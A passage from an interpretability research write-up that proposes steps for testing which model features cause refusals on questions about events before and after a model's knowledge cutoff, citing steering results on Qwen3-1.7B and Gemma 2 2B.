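The Qwen results suggest which questions to use. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 140 questions about events before its cutoff and 95 about events after it. In the older group, nothing in the question usually prompts a refusal. In the recent group, a year or date often does. The researcher would have to check the recent group first, because 400 of the benchmark's reference answers to such questions remain unverified. She could then proceed in four steps:

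1. Find features that are active when the model refuses, and keep the correctly answered questions on which they are inactive.
2. On each of these questions, set each feature to its usual value on refusals and let the model write a full reply. Do the same with random directions of equal size.
3. For features that produce a refusal, record which rules cite their inactivity.
4. Change each question gradually, for example by using a less familiar name or a later year, until the model refuses. Then hold the cited features at zero and see whether the model answers again.

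Under the comparison rule, the refusal features count as causes in both groups if the comparison prompt is a refused question. Under the suppression rule, they probably count mainly in the recent group, and only if an active feature is suppressing them. Under the policy of answering when the answer is known, they count in neither group. The frequency rule gives the same result for both groups if the researcher measures frequency over all questions, but may give different results if she measures it within each group.

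Step 4 tests the citations on new prompts. A rule does well if the few features it cites account for most of the later refusals. A rule that cites nothing predicts none of them. The test favours features that respond to the kinds of change the researcher makes, so adding a harmful request to the question would favour H. She would need to choose several kinds of change in advance and report the results for each separately.

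Step 2 requires a full reply because the first word can be misleading. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* pushed the activations on 30 correctly answered questions towards refusal by 0.9 times their length. The model opened 63 per cent of its replies with typical refusal wording, but 57 per cent of the replies still gave the correct answer.

The result of adding a feature also depends on the strength used. One Qwen feature promotes "As", the usual first word of the model's refusals. It was active on every refusal, with an average value of 268, but also on 49 per cent of wrong answers. On 30 wrongly answered questions, adding its direction at a strength of 200 never made a refusal opening the most likely next word, while 750 always did. If the dictionary's directions have length 1, the feature's average value on refusals lies between these strengths, where the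 effect is uncertain.

Step 4 may be harder than step 2 in some models. In the same study, pushing Gemma 2 2B towards refusal at moderate strengths turned 30 to 40 per cent of its wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20 per cent for random directions. Pushing it away from refusal left at least 26 of 30 refusals in place. If holding one feature at zero rarely restores the answer, the researcher would have to repeat the step with groups of features before concluding that a rule had cited the wrong one.
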